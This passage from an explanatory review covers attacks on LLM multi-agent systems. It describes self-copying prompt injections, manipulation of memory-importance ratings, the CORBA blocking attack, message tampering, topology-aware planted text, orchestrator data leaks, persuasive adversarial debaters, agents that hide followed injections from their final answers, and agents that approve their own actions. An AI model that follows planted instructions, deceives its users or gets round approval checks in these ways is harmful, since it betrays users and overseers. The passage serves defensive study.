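Gu and colleagues also describe the spread with a formula. Let $c_t$ be the share of agents that carry the picture in round $t$. A questioner that carries it passes it to a clean answerer with probability $\beta$, and a carrier loses it in any given round with probability $\gamma$. For a large group,

$$c_{t+1} = (1-\gamma)\,c_t + \frac{\beta\, c_t\,(1-c_t)}{2}$$

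The first term counts the carriers that still have the picture, and the second counts the new ones. The equation divides by two because only half of the agents ask questions in each round.

For example, if 100 of 1,000 agents carry the picture, they form 500 pairs, and in 9% of the pairs (45) a carrier questions a clean agent. With an 80% chance of passing the picture on ($\beta = 0.8$), these pairs produce 36 new carriers. With a 10% chance that a carrier loses the picture ($\gamma = 0.1$), 10 of the old carriers lose it, so the next round starts with 126. If $\gamma$ were 0.5, 50 would lose it, and the next round would start with 86.

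An infection that starts small grows only if $\beta > 2\gamma$, and it then levels off at a share of $1 - 2\gamma/\beta$ of agents, which is 75% in the example with $\gamma = 0.1$. Otherwise, it eventually dies out. A defence can therefore miss some transmissions, as long as agents recover fast enough. In the experiments, an agent recovered when newer images pushed the picture out of its album. In one test, 54% of agents were infected after 16 rounds when albums held two images, compared with 78% when they held ten.

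A larger group is no safer below the threshold, and it is hardly safer above it because the infection grows exponentially at first. With perfect transmission and no recovery, a group a thousand times larger would take only about 17 more rounds to infect by this formula (the paper gives 14, from a continuous approximation). But the formula assumes that every agent is equally likely to meet every other, which is not true of office assistants. Gu and colleagues leave open how to build a practical defence that meets the condition.

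### Text that repeats itself

Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, made malicious text spread among agents running on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They put the text in a synthetic email, PDF or web page. The agent that read it passed its output down a chain of agents with roles such as summariser, editor and writer. The text contained instructions for each agent to drop its own task, carry out the attacker's and copy the whole text into its output. The last agent left the text out of its output, so the user would see a malicious link or a false claim but not the instructions behind it.

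A comparison version reached the next agent but did not ask it to copy the text further. When every agent could read the full message history, the self-copying text succeeded 13.92% more often with GPT-4o in attacks that ended in a scam, a malicious link or manipulated content. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, it was 209% more effective. The gap for GPT-4o was small because a shared history already does much of the copying.

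When agents saw only part of the history, the self-copying text succeeded about 20% less often, because the chain ended if any agent failed to repeat it. The version that did not copy itself rarely got past two agents. Limiting what each agent can read therefore stops ordinary injections from travelling far, but not self-copying ones.

The attack worked more often on GPT-4o than on the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. Lee and Tiwari still call GPT-4o better at recognising the attack, because it ignored the planted text in 66% of cases, compared with 9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. These figures come from a breakdown of why attacks failed, so they are probably shares of failed attacks, not of all attempts. If so, GPT-3.5 Turbo was safer mostly because it made mistakes, such as copying the text incompletely or doing nothing. Neither result is strong evidence about models from 2026, which copy text more reliably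 and have had more training against planted instructions.

### What stays in memory

In another test, Lee and Tiwari simulated a town of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs. They began by overwriting one agent's instructions, which takes more access than planting a web page. Before each conversation, software loaded three of an agent's memories into its prompt, chosen by how recent, relevant and important they were. A language model rated importance from 1 to 10.

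GPT-4o gave the infectious text an average rating of 1.94, so agents loaded other memories instead, and the infection died out after about three turns. The researchers then added a line aimed at the model doing the rating. The average rose to 10, and the text spread to the whole town in 4.7 turns with 10 agents and about 11 turns with 50. Loading a memory also made it count as recent again, so text that got into the prompt once was more likely to be loaded again.

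The agents in the town had no shared memory, so the text had to pass through a conversation each time. The office assistant's shared notes file would make it easier for text to spread. Suppose a web page claims that the trade fair wants all correspondence copied to a certain address. The web reader reports this as a fact about the fair, and the orchestrator saves it in the notes. The next day, the file reader includes it in a summary for the employee's colleagues.

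If the website's owner deleted the page now, the copies would remain. Restarting the web reader would clear its prompt, but the orchestrator would still load the note next week. Deleting the note would leave the summary, and a search for the page's original wording would probably miss it because the file reader wrote it in different words. Anyone trying to remove every copy needs a provenance record that shows which texts came from which. They also have to find any actions that agents have already taken because of those texts.

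Yang and colleagues find that researchers have studied recovery much less than spread. Recovery is even harder if agents can create other agents, because a new agent may start with a copy of its creator's memory and some of its permissions, and both can outlast the creator.

### Agents that stop one another from working

Some attackers want to stop the team from working or to run up its costs. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CORBA*, tested an instruction that makes an agent repeat the instruction to itself and to the agents it can reach, instead of doing its job. The agent stays blocked because it keeps receiving its own output, and its neighbours get blocked because they receive that output too. The instruction contains nothing that a model would recognise as harmful, so training a model to refuse dangerous requests does little to stop it.

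The agents ran on GPT-4o mini, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo or Gemini 2.0 Flash, in the AutoGen and Camel frameworks. The researchers put the instruction into one randomly chosen agent and measured the share of agents that ended up blocked, averaged over ten runs. In teams of ten that shared one conversation, the share with GPT-4o mini was 79% in AutoGen and 92% in Camel. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, it was 30% in AutoGen and 36% in Camel.

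Zhou and colleagues conclude that their attack outperforms an older one, which tells an agent to repeat its last action many times and ask others to do the same. This was true with GPT-4 for every team size, but with GPT-3.5 Turbo the older attack blocked more agents in all six comparisons, perhaps because its simpler instruction was easier to follow.

CORBA's advantage over the older attack was clearest when agents could message only some of the others. In a chain, the older attack blocked 43% to 45% of the agents, and CORBA blocked 78% to 88%. CORBA was also strongest in a star, where it blocked 92% to 98% and peaked after about four turns.

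### Changing a message on its way

All of these attacks rely on an agent passing on the attacker's text, but an attacker who can intercept messages doesn't need that. *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) assumed that the attacker could read and change everything sent to one agent, but could not touch the agent itself or any other message. This might happen if the agents run on different companies' servers and nobody protects the connection. The attacker used its own language model to write the changes. After each exchange, that model assessed how close the team was to the attacker's goal and adjusted its next message.

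Most of the agents ran on GPT-4o. In one test, the attacker tried to make the team give wrong answers to multiple-choice biology questions. With AutoGen, the attack worked in 93% of cases when three agents were arranged in a chain, but in 44% when all three could talk to one another. The agent after the victim in the chain heard only from the victim, whereas agents that could all talk to one another could object.

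The other agents objected less when the attacker wanted to add something rather than cause an error. On programming tasks, the attacker tried to add a function that scans the user's files, and in AutoGen this worked in 77% to 97% of cases, whatever the topology. The program still did what the user had asked for, so the other agents had little reason to reject the added function. Timing also mattered. In the mesh, tampering with the messages to the last speaker raised the success rate on biology questions from 44% to 95%.

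The attack had very different results in two frameworks that organize agents as a software team. In MetaGPT, which passes work down a chain from product manager to engineer, it succeeded in 76% to 100% of cases, wherever the attacker intervened. In ChatDev, it never succeeded through the agents playing the chief executive and the chief product officer, but it did in 45% to 69% of cases through the chief technology officer and the programmer. He et al. explain that ChatDev specifies the goal and expected output of each phase, so an early agent that has to deliver one particular item has nowhere to insert a harmful function.

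Signed messages would expose such changes. But Yang and colleagues point out that checking messages individually can miss harmful content, because pieces that look harmless separately can combine into something harmful.

### Which topology carries an attack furthest?

*Don't Trust Your Upstream* (Liang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker with less access, who can send the team ordinary requests, read its answers and plant content where one of the agents will find it. The target is another agent that can run commands and has no direct contact with outsiders. The attacker uses the answers to work out which agents exist and which of them communicate with each other, then chooses a route to the target and writes the planted text so that each agent on the route has a plausible reason to pass the rest of it along.

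Liang and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, in three frameworks and five topologies. They counted an attack as successful if the target agent carried out the attacker's instruction. Success rates ranged from 40% to 78%. The average across all settings was 50% for GPT-4o, 57% for DeepSeek-R1 and 66% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The table compares the effect of topology in the three studies, using simple averages of their published results. The column for He and colleagues covers only AutoGen.

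| Topology | Agents blocked (Zhou and colleagues) | Successful tampering (He and colleagues) | Planted text that reached its target (Liang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 95% | not tested | 64% |
| Tree | 80% | 75% | 61% |
| Ring | 91% | not tested | 57% |
| Chain | 83% | 91% | 54% |
| Mesh | not tested | 80% | 51% |
| Random links | 72% | 70% | not tested |

The chain was the most vulnerable to tampering but one of the least vulnerable to planted text, probably mostly because the attackers start in different places. Someone who tampers with a message in the middle of a short chain is one step from the final answer. Planted text enters at the edge and may have to pass through several agents, each of which can shorten or reword it. A star shortens that path because everything goes through one well-connected agent. The tampering results also don't separate the effects of topology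 and size, since the chain and the mesh had three agents and the tree had six.

So no topology is safest in general. In the office assistant, the star helps an attacker who owns a website, because only the orchestrator stands between the web reader and the code runner. Cutting the link between those two agents would make the assistant safer but less useful.

Planted text doesn't spread this well unless the attacker tailors it to the team. When Liang and colleagues had the first agent send the text everywhere, without using knowledge of the topology, success rates for harmful goals mostly fell below 10%. Two older attacks that fooled single agents in 37% to 77% of attempts never got a team to perform a harmful action such as deleting a file. That comparison makes teams look somewhat more resistant than they are, because a single agent counted as fooled if it merely clicked a malicious pop-up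 or gave a wrong answer.

The researchers also attacked local copies of two popular applications, GPT Researcher and TradingAgents, and succeeded in 17 of 20 scenarios. They could try up to ten versions of the planted text in each scenario, so a single version would work less than 85% of the time. In two of the three failures, the text ended up in a saved report that no agent read again. It could still do harm if a person later gave that report to the system. In the third, the application turned its input into tables of numbers, which left hardly any room for instructions.

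### Private data behind a clean answer

Suppose a colleague asks the shared office assistant whether the manager is free at ten on Thursday. The file reader opens the manager's calendar and tells the orchestrator that she has a hospital appointment. The orchestrator answers that she isn't free then. The answer reveals nothing private, but the appointment is now in the orchestrator's prompt and the message log, and possibly in the shared notes, where another agent can find it.

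AgentLeak, one of the studies that Yang and colleagues review, measures leakage in the channels between agents, because a tester who reads only the final answers would miss it and conclude that the assistant keeps secrets well. Whether a leaked detail does harm depends on who can read it. If all five agents run on the employee's computer, perhaps nobody else can, but if one belongs to a supplier, the supplier has learned about the appointment. The file reader could have avoided this by reporting only that the manager was busy, but it would have needed the information that the orchestrator required nothing more.

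The orchestrator is the most likely place for a leak because it reads every specialist's reports. OMNI-LEAK, another study in the review, examines leaks through an orchestrator. The colleague may have no access to the manager's calendar, but she can ask the orchestrator about it, and the answer may already be in the orchestrator's prompt. This can happen even if the developer gives each specialist the right permissions, because those permissions apply to files and not to the text the orchestrator passes on.

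Lee and Tiwari tested a deliberate version of this. Their planted text included a space for data, and each infected agent could add to that space before passing the text on. One agent read the malicious document, one copied personal details from a table into the space, and one wrote a program to send them to the attacker. An attack counted as successful only if all three agents did their part.

With three agents and a shared history, the self-copying text worked better for stealing data than the version without copying. In larger teams, the latter did better, by 8.48% on average. Lee and Tiwari think this is because the agents had difficulty repeating the text exactly while also collecting and handing over data. With only a partial history, the version without copying seldom reached the third agent, so it was ineffective for stealing data.

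Attackers may also want information about the system itself. Yang and colleagues cite MASLeak, which studies how to extract a team's prompts, tools and architecture. A company may regard these as trade secrets, and an attacker can use them to plan an attack. Liang and colleagues show that this information has little protection. They sent teams running on GPT-4o harmless-looking requests that asked each agent to describe its role and its neighbours, then used a language model to piece the answers together.

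The resulting map gets a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means that it includes every agent and every link and no invented ones. The average over five topologies and three frameworks was 0.94, and the lowest score was about 0.90, for a star topology. The agents revealed this information by giving helpful answers. Forbidding such questions altogether would be awkward, because a colleague may have a good reason to ask the office assistant which agents worked on her request.

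### Permitted answers that reveal a salary

Private data can leak even when every message follows the rules, as when Ko and colleagues' contractor worked out a salary from two agents' answers. Totals can also reveal a salary. Suppose the temporary worker in the department may see total costs but not anyone's pay. A finance agent tells him that the six members of the department earn €312,000 a year in total. A project agent tells him that salaries on the office move total €228,000 a year, and a directory agent lists the people who work on it full time, who are everyone in the department except the manager. He subtracts the second total from the first and learns that she earns €84,000.

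Each agent followed its instructions. The finance agent did not have the project agent's answer, and neither figure was secret. A filter that searched the answers for individual salaries would have found none, because the temporary worker did the last step himself.

To prevent such a leak, some part of the system would have to track what each person has already learned and work out what a new answer would add. This would require a central record of everyone's questions, which would itself contain private data. The safeguard would also fail if the temporary worker asked a friend to get the second total. A simpler rule is to refuse any total that differs from an earlier one by a single person, but the finance agent would then have to reject some reasonable requests, such as the cost of a project involving five of the six.

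Yang and colleagues list 11 works as primary evidence on leakage between agents, the same number as for spread. They find little work on whether restrictions stay attached to information when an agent rewords it. If the manager marks her budget confidential, the mark is on the file, so the file reader's two-sentence summary doesn't show that the restriction still applies.

### Networks that anyone can join

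Most experiments so far have used closed teams, in which the researchers chose the members beforehand and decided which of them could communicate. Standards such as A2A let agents from many organisations find one another and exchange work. In an open network like this, agents come and go, and there may be no complete list of them.

This weakens Gu and colleagues' finding that an infection below their threshold dies out, which holds only if the attacker acts once. Suppose that in the example with 1,000 agents, $\beta = 0.8$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the attacker replaces ten clean agents with infected ones in every round. By the same formula, the infection settles at about 77 agents instead of disappearing, and stays there as long as the attacker keeps going. A network that admits anyone can't easily prevent this, because it has no reliable way to tell a new member from an old attacker with a new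 name.

Yang and colleagues find that researchers have paid less attention to systems that admit agents, change routes or reassign roles while running. AgentWorm, one of the newer works they cite, follows an attack through messages, stored text and the resulting actions. The lack of controlled experiments on such systems matters because real systems don't always keep to the connections their designers planned. In July 2026, during an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another communicated on a large scale, according to an investigation by the evaluation organisation METR.

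## Can a few compromised agents change what the group decides?

In the office assistant, the orchestrator makes the decisions. For an important question, a developer might prefer to have a group of agents decide, so that honest agents can outvote one that an attacker controls. Suppose the employee receives an invoice that seems to come from the trade fair, and five agents have to decide whether it is genuine.

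### Voting, debating and judging

In a vote, the agents answer separately and the most common answer wins, so an attacker who controls one agent gets one vote.

In a debate, the agents also start with separate answers. They then read one another's answers and arguments and may change their own, usually over a few rounds, before they vote. Debate is at best slightly more accurate than voting alone, and it gives a compromised agent a chance to persuade honest ones.

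A third option is to have one agent read all the answers and decide. This judge can side with the only agent that noticed the wrong bank details, which a vote would never do. But an attacker who controls or misleads the judge can change the group's decision without controlling most of the agents.

### How much two bad votes cost

Suppose each of the five agents is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, so one agent's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The majority is right if three, four or all five agents are right:

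$$10 \times 0.8^3 \times 0.2^2 + 5 \times 0.8^4 \times 0.2 + 0.8^5 = 0.942$$

If five honest agents are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right 94.2% of the time. If an attacker makes one of them vote wrongly, the majority is right 81.9% of the time, which is barely better than a single honest agent. If the attacker controls two agents, all three of the others must be right, which happens 51.2% of the time (0.8³). Asking a single honest agent would then be much more reliable.

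Adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right, as long as the attacker can't compromise more of them. With two compromised agents among eleven, the majority is right 91.4% of the time. A team can also give more weight to agents that were reliable in the past. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh, 2025) tested this with three adversaries among five agents.

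### Five readers of one page

These figures hold only if the agents make mistakes independently. If all five agents check the invoice's bank details against the same web page, they have only one piece of evidence, and an attacker who forges that page will probably mislead all five.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the page is false, and a false page misleads every agent. When the page is true, the agents make independent mistakes as before. The majority is then right 84.8% of the time (0.9 × 94.2%), and adding more agents cannot raise this above 90%. Having one agent look up the bank details in last year's contract would be more useful.

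Statisticians describe this with an effective number of voters. If $n$ agents' mistakes have a correlation of $\rho$, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical, then

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

If the correlation between agents is 0.5, five of them count as about 1.7 independent ones. Yang and colleagues note that sharing a model, prompt or search tool can make agents dependent, just as reading the same page can. Compromised agents can also coordinate secretly through ordinary-looking messages, so their agreement doesn't prove that they reached it independently.

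Debate makes agents less independent even when nobody attacks them. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) ran debates among three copies of the same model, using Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B in turn. In a control, the agents reconsidered their answers for the same number of rounds without seeing one another's answers. Debate was about one percentage point more accurate than a vote among independent agents for two of the models, and the gain for the third was too small to be sure of. But all three agents agreed on a wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often after debate than in the control. In longer debates, the three agents' votes together were worth close to one independent vote.

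Batra and colleagues also made agents answer immediately after reading the others' messages, before writing any reasoning. When an agent on Qwen3.5-9B changed its answer in a debate, it had already given the new answer at this point in 65.4% of cases, compared with 22.3% in the control. The agent therefore often wrote its argument after making the decision, and an orchestrator that reads the argument can't tell whether the agent checked the claim or just adopted it.

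A stated track record influenced all three models more than a professional title did. A compromised agent might therefore be more persuasive if it invented a good track record.

### One persuasive agent

In *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2024), three agents debated for three rounds. One of them, the adversary, received a wrong answer and instructions to convince the others of it. The questions tested general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and law. The models, all now old, were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 1.5 14B and Yi 1.5 9B.

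The adversary generally lowered the team's accuracy by 10% to almost 40%. The adversary also had a vote, so some of this loss required no persuasion. On a yes-or-no question, three independent agents that are each right 80% of the time have a correct majority 89.6% of the time. If one of them always votes wrongly, the majority is correct only when the other two are both right, which happens 64% of the time.

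The change from the first round to the last is a better measure of persuasion. With GPT-3.5, accuracy fell by 20 to 30 percentage points during the debate, and agreement with the adversary rose by 28 to 40 points. With GPT-4o, agreement with the adversary fell on all four tests, while accuracy fell by as much as 6 points on some and rose by as much as 9 on others. The adversary apparently ran on the same model as its targets, so these results reflect both how well a model persuades and how well it resists. When the GPT-4o adversary could choose the most convincing of several arguments, accuracy on the misconceptions test fell by 5 points instead of rising by 2.6.

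Longer debates didn't help. In tests with up to nine rounds, agents that had accepted the wrong answer kept it. Teams of up to six agents were more accurate overall but still lost accuracy from round to round. Warning the agents that one of them might be an adversary helped some models but not others.

A malicious agent can mislead a group even when it has no vote. *Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) placed one such agent among three honest agents running on Qwen3.5-9B and counted only the honest agents' final answers. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test, the new attack cut accuracy from 69% to 25%, while the strongest earlier attack cut it to 43%. A language model monitoring the debates flagged 13% of those with the new attack and 59% of those with the earlier one.

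Ju and colleagues trained the insider on a simulation of the honest agents built from logs of past conversations. The insider also knew the honest agents' instructions. An attacker who controls only a web page would have neither the logs nor the instructions, although the attack also worked on other models without retraining. Qwen3.5-9B is a small model, so the 25% figure is weak evidence about the largest current models. Training the honest agents on examples of the attack removed most of its effect.

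### Where a faulty agent does the most harm

An agent can also spoil a decision by doing its own work badly. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) compared six systems covering three structures, running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They made one agent faulty at a time, either by rewriting its role so that it made subtle mistakes or by inserting errors into its messages. The tasks were programming, mathematics, translation and judging which of two texts was better.

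| Structure | Systems | Faulty agent | Average loss of performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | MetaGPT, Self-collaboration | The programmer | 23.7% |
| Flat, with all agents talking to one another | Camel, SPP | The assistant or programmer | 10.5% |
| Hierarchy | MAD, AgentVerse | A debater or solver | 5.5% |

Huang and colleagues recommend hierarchies, in which a higher-level agent compares several versions of an answer. In the chains, the faulty programmer was the only one, so the benefit may come more from having several agents do the same job than from having one agent in charge. The office assistant has an orchestrator but only one specialist for each job. If the file reader reports a false hotel rate, the orchestrator has nothing to compare it with.

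The choice of tasks also favours hierarchies in this comparison. Faulty agents did the most harm in programming, with an average loss of 22.6%, and the least in translation, with 4.7%. Both hierarchies did all four tasks, but one of the two chains and one of the two flat systems did only programming. The choice of tasks can't explain why the chains did worse than the flat systems, because both had the same mix. The paper's conclusion also gives different losses for the hierarchies, 12.1% and 9.2% for the two ways of introducing errors, which don't average to 5.5%.

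Faulty agents did more harm when they gave instructions to other agents. In MetaGPT, the programming score was 26.8 out of 100 with a faulty engineer and 22.0 with a faulty product manager. A compromised orchestrator would probably harm the office assistant more than any compromised specialist would.

Some errors improved the results. An obvious mistake sometimes led another agent to ask for a correction, and the faulty agent then fixed older mistakes too. Subtle errors were more harmful. For example, a false comment that someone had fixed a bug could lead agents in all six systems to accept incorrect code.

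In the Self-collaboration chain, a faulty programmer agent lowered the score from 76.2 to 43.3. The score rose to 75.0 when Huang and colleagues let agents challenge one another and added an inspector that corrected messages. But the inspector was honest, and an attacker who controlled it could change every message.

### Misleading honest agents with true statements

A group can reach a false conclusion even if all its agents are honest and everything they read is true. Suppose an agent reads two true posts, one reporting that a hotel hired new kitchen staff in May and the other that several guests fell ill that month. The agent may conclude that the new staff caused the illness, although that isn't in either post.

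In *Lying with Truths*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this with social media posts about six news events, including the Charlie Hebdo attack and the Germanwings crash. The attacker's agents selected and arranged true posts to suggest a false explanation, then published them through several fake accounts. For each false explanation, five analyst agents read the posts separately and reported what they thought had happened. The attack succeeded if an analyst accepted the false explanation.

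The average success rate was 74.4% for eight proprietary models and 70.6% for six open-weight ones. Rates for individual models ranged from 42.4% with Claude 4.5 Haiku to 91.5% with Claude 3 Haiku. When a single model did the selection work of all the attacker's agents, the success rate on the Charlie Hebdo posts dropped from 77.0% to 26.8%.

Hu and colleagues then tried to correct the analysts' mistakes with either a majority vote or a judge that could read the original posts. Both methods led to the false explanation in more than half of cases, and the judge did only slightly better than the vote. The analysts worked separately, but they had all read the same selection of posts. Checking whether each post was true wouldn't have exposed the attack either.

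The paper claims that better reasoning makes models easier to mislead, but the evidence is mixed. Among the open-weight models, the attack succeeded in 79.2% of cases with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, and 67.1% with the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B. But GPT-4.1 was harder to mislead (65.9%) than the smaller GPT-4.1 nano (85.5%). *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models and reasoning models were harder to persuade. Models may need different abilities to resist someone else's argument and to resist a story they put together themselves.

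### Three bad agents among seven

Computer scientists have long studied how a group of computers can agree when some of them are faulty. In the worst case, called a Byzantine fault, a member may do anything, including sending different answers to different members. The classical bound says that a method for reaching agreement can be guaranteed to work only if fewer than one third of the members are faulty. For $n$ members, of which $f$ are faulty,

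$$n > 3f$$

Yang and colleagues give the example of seven agents, three of them malicious. This exceeds the bound, which requires a group to have more than three times as many members as faulty ones. A group of seven can therefore tolerate two faulty members, and it would need ten members to tolerate three.

The limit is a third rather than a half because faulty members may also stay silent. In a group of seven with three faulty members, an honest member can count on receiving only four answers, including its own. Up to three of those could come from faulty members, leaving one honest answer. In a group of ten with three faulty members, it can count on seven answers. At least four of those are honest and can outvote the other three.

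A simple vote can tolerate more bad agents if someone trustworthy counts it. Four honest agents that agree will outvote three compromised ones. The orchestrator could count the votes for the office assistant, but the decision would then depend on the orchestrator again. The one-third bound applies to groups without a trusted counter, and some systems with signed messages and guaranteed delivery times can exceed it.

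Even when the number of compromised agents is within the theorem's bound, the honest agents are guaranteed only to agree, not to be right. A suitable method guarantees that they end with the same answer, and that they keep their answer if they all started with the same one. If they all start with a false answer from the same page, they will therefore agree on it. The group can also often be wrong without such a page. Suppose three of ten agents are compromised and vote for the wrong answer, while the other seven are each independently right 80% of the time. A correct majority then requires at least six of the seven to be right, which happens 57.7% of the time.

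In the debates that Ju and colleagues studied, one of the four agents was an insider, which satisfies the bound. They also tested a game in which three honest agents only had to meet at the same point on a line within ten rounds. The insider lowered their success rate from 46% to 14%. These results are consistent with the theorem, which guarantees that a suitable method exists but not that every conversation will work. The theorem also assumes that honest members follow the method exactly, whereas an attacker can persuade an honest language-model agent to change its answer.

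Another assumption is that the group has a fixed list of members, each with one identity that the others can recognise. If an attacker who controls three of ten agents can add two more under new names, five of twelve are compromised, but a group needs at least sixteen members to tolerate five. Yang and colleagues therefore consider a claim about what share of bad agents a group can tolerate incomplete unless it specifies who may join and how much trust new agents inherit. Even with a fixed list, one planted instruction could compromise all ten agents if they run on the same model and read the same page.

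## Can the person in the loop be counted on to catch an attack?

If all the agents in a team read the same forged page, the employee may be the only one who hasn't. Her approval is therefore a useful check, because text written to mislead a language model doesn't affect her directly. But almost everything she knows about the task comes from the orchestrator, so an attacker who misleads the agents can also influence what she reads before she decides.

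### How an attack gets past the employee

Some attacks don't need the employee's approval. Suppose the trade fair's page contains a forged notice that visitors must pay for tickets today, into a new bank account. The web reader passes this on, and the orchestrator gives her the price, the deadline and the account number. She would probably be wary of the same message in an email from a stranger. But when it comes from her own assistant, next to a correct hotel rate, it looks like the answer to her question, and she makes the payment herself.

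Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, call this agent-mediated deception. They argue that people wonder whether an unexpected email is safe, but when they look at a task they have delegated, they wonder whether it is done.

A summary can also hide where an instruction came from. Suppose the page contains an instruction for visitors to send a list of attendees to an outside address. The web reader reports this as a booking requirement, and the orchestrator adds "Send the list of attendees to the organiser" to the plan. The employee can't tell from this line that a web page suggested the step, so she may assume it follows from her own request.

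The hijacked code runner had the same problem. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that inside a sub-agent, the orchestrator's instruction takes the place of the user's message.

Finally, an approval request can misdescribe the action. The mail agent may be about to send the cost estimate to finance with a copy to a stranger. If a language model writes the request, text planted in its prompt by an attacker can lead it to describe this harmful action as routine, and the employee may see only "Send the cost estimate to finance". The attacker can therefore forge a request without touching the approval window. It is safer for the program to fill the window with the actual recipients and attachments, although the employee still has to notice the unfamiliar address.

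Checking the result afterwards may not help. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) found with four models that an agent can follow a planted instruction and leave no trace of it in its final answer, if it then returns to the user's task. In this example, the orchestrator would correctly report that finance has the estimate.

### Attacks on Magentic-UI

Mozannar and colleagues tested Magentic-UI on 24 attack scenarios. In four, the user directly asked for something risky, such as reading a private key that gives access to other computers. Seven used tricks that also work on people, including a fake browser update and a sign-up form that asked for highly sensitive information. Twelve hid instructions in a file or web page, usually one that the agents had to summarise. In the last, the agents were told to open Magentic-UI's own interface and approve plans as if they were the user.

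With the default settings, none of the attacks succeeded. In 18 scenarios, the agents stopped and asked for approval of a risky action or a new plan. In three, they ignored the planted instructions and wrote the summary. In another, they left a phishing site and searched elsewhere. In the last two, they printed system settings that contained no secret keys and failed to open the blocked interface, respectively.

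In most scenarios, then, success meant that the system asked a person. The paper reports no decisions by real users in these scenarios, so the tests show that the system would ask, but not whether people would answer correctly.

A wrong answer would often have done little damage, because the agents worked in isolated containers and used a fresh browser without the user's logins. In three of the direct requests, for example, letting the agents read a file made no difference because the file wasn't in the container.

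The researchers also tested a version running on GPT-4o with the safeguards switched off. The tricks aimed at people still failed. But by varying the wording of the hidden instructions, the researchers got the agents to steal private keys, create a lasting access key for the programming site GitHub, and search email for one-time login codes. They also got the agents to log into Magentic-UI's interface and approve their own actions. Requiring a person's approval doesn't protect against attacks if the agents can give that approval themselves, so the approval window has to be somewhere they can't reach.

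The comparison is good evidence that the system needed safeguards. It doesn't show how much the approvals contributed, because the researchers removed them together with the isolation. The number of scenarios is also small. Even with a random sample of real attacks, 24 failures in a row would be compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 12%. The developers chose these scenarios rather than sampling them at random, and the paper doesn't say whether they tried as many wordings against the default version as against the weakened one.

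### How often people say yes

Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic had earlier put the figure at 93%. When people face so many requests that they stop paying close attention, Anthropic calls it approval fatigue.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most requests are probably safe. If ten of 1,000 requests are dangerous and a user rejects 30, she may have caught all ten or none. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, which suggests that they read plans more closely than single commands. But a plan also gives them more reasons to say no that are unrelated to safety, such as personal preferences.

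Many users choose not to be asked for permission. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either used a mode that skips permission requests or told Claude Code to stop asking about commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that skips requests.

Experienced users approve fewer actions individually but interrupt the agent more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* (2026), which covers an earlier Anthropic study, reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and that experienced users give the agent more autonomy. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's text, reports that interruptions rise with experience from 5% of turns to about 9%.

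Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, since someone who approves every action has less need to interrupt. But stepping in is a weaker defence against an attack, because it helps only if the person is watching and the problem is visible, and it can't undo an email the agent has already sent.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked with Claude Code on projects set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

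The testers had less to lose than people working on their own files, so real users might do better. But the command was in plain view, and an attacker would try to disguise it. Fatigue may not explain all of the decline during the session. Anthropic doesn't say how the moment of the swap was chosen. If it came at about the same time in every session, the testers who had already answered 50 requests were the fastest to click, and they may have been less careful from the start.

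Anthropic published the experiment to support replacing most of these requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The company's interest in the result is a reason to want an independent repeat, but the 13.6% figure would be reassuring only after correcting for a very large bias in the company's favour.

### Do people notice a manipulated agent?

Li and colleagues tested subtler attacks on 303 people recruited online, most of whom had a degree and used AI agents regularly. Each participant did three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job applicant, answering email or planning a trip, with a single agent running on GPT-4o. The researchers had manipulated every agent through the content it read, its memory or its tools. In the trip task, for example, a tampered tool description made the agent inflate a competitor's price so that the user would choose the attacker's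 preferred company.

Each participant got one of three kinds of warning. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

- With a single notice at the start, 8.6% noticed something and 2.7% could say what was wrong.
- With a reminder next to every answer, 20% noticed something.
- With an alert that stopped the work when the agent's output was suspicious, 25% noticed something and 17.2% could say what was wrong.

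The exact rates are uncertain because the paper's figures are inconsistent. Each group had about 100 people according to the text, but the tables list 183 in the first group and 60 in each of the others. In one table, 85 of the 303 participants (28%) noticed an attack, twice the overall rate of 14.1% in another table. The lower rate may be the share of tasks in which a participant noticed an attack, and the higher rate may be the share of participants who noticed something in at least one of their three tasks.

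The study had no group with an honest agent, so some participants might have reported something unusual even if the agent had been honest. If so, real detection was even worse than the figures suggest. GPT-4o's age matters little because the experiment measured how people responded to its output.

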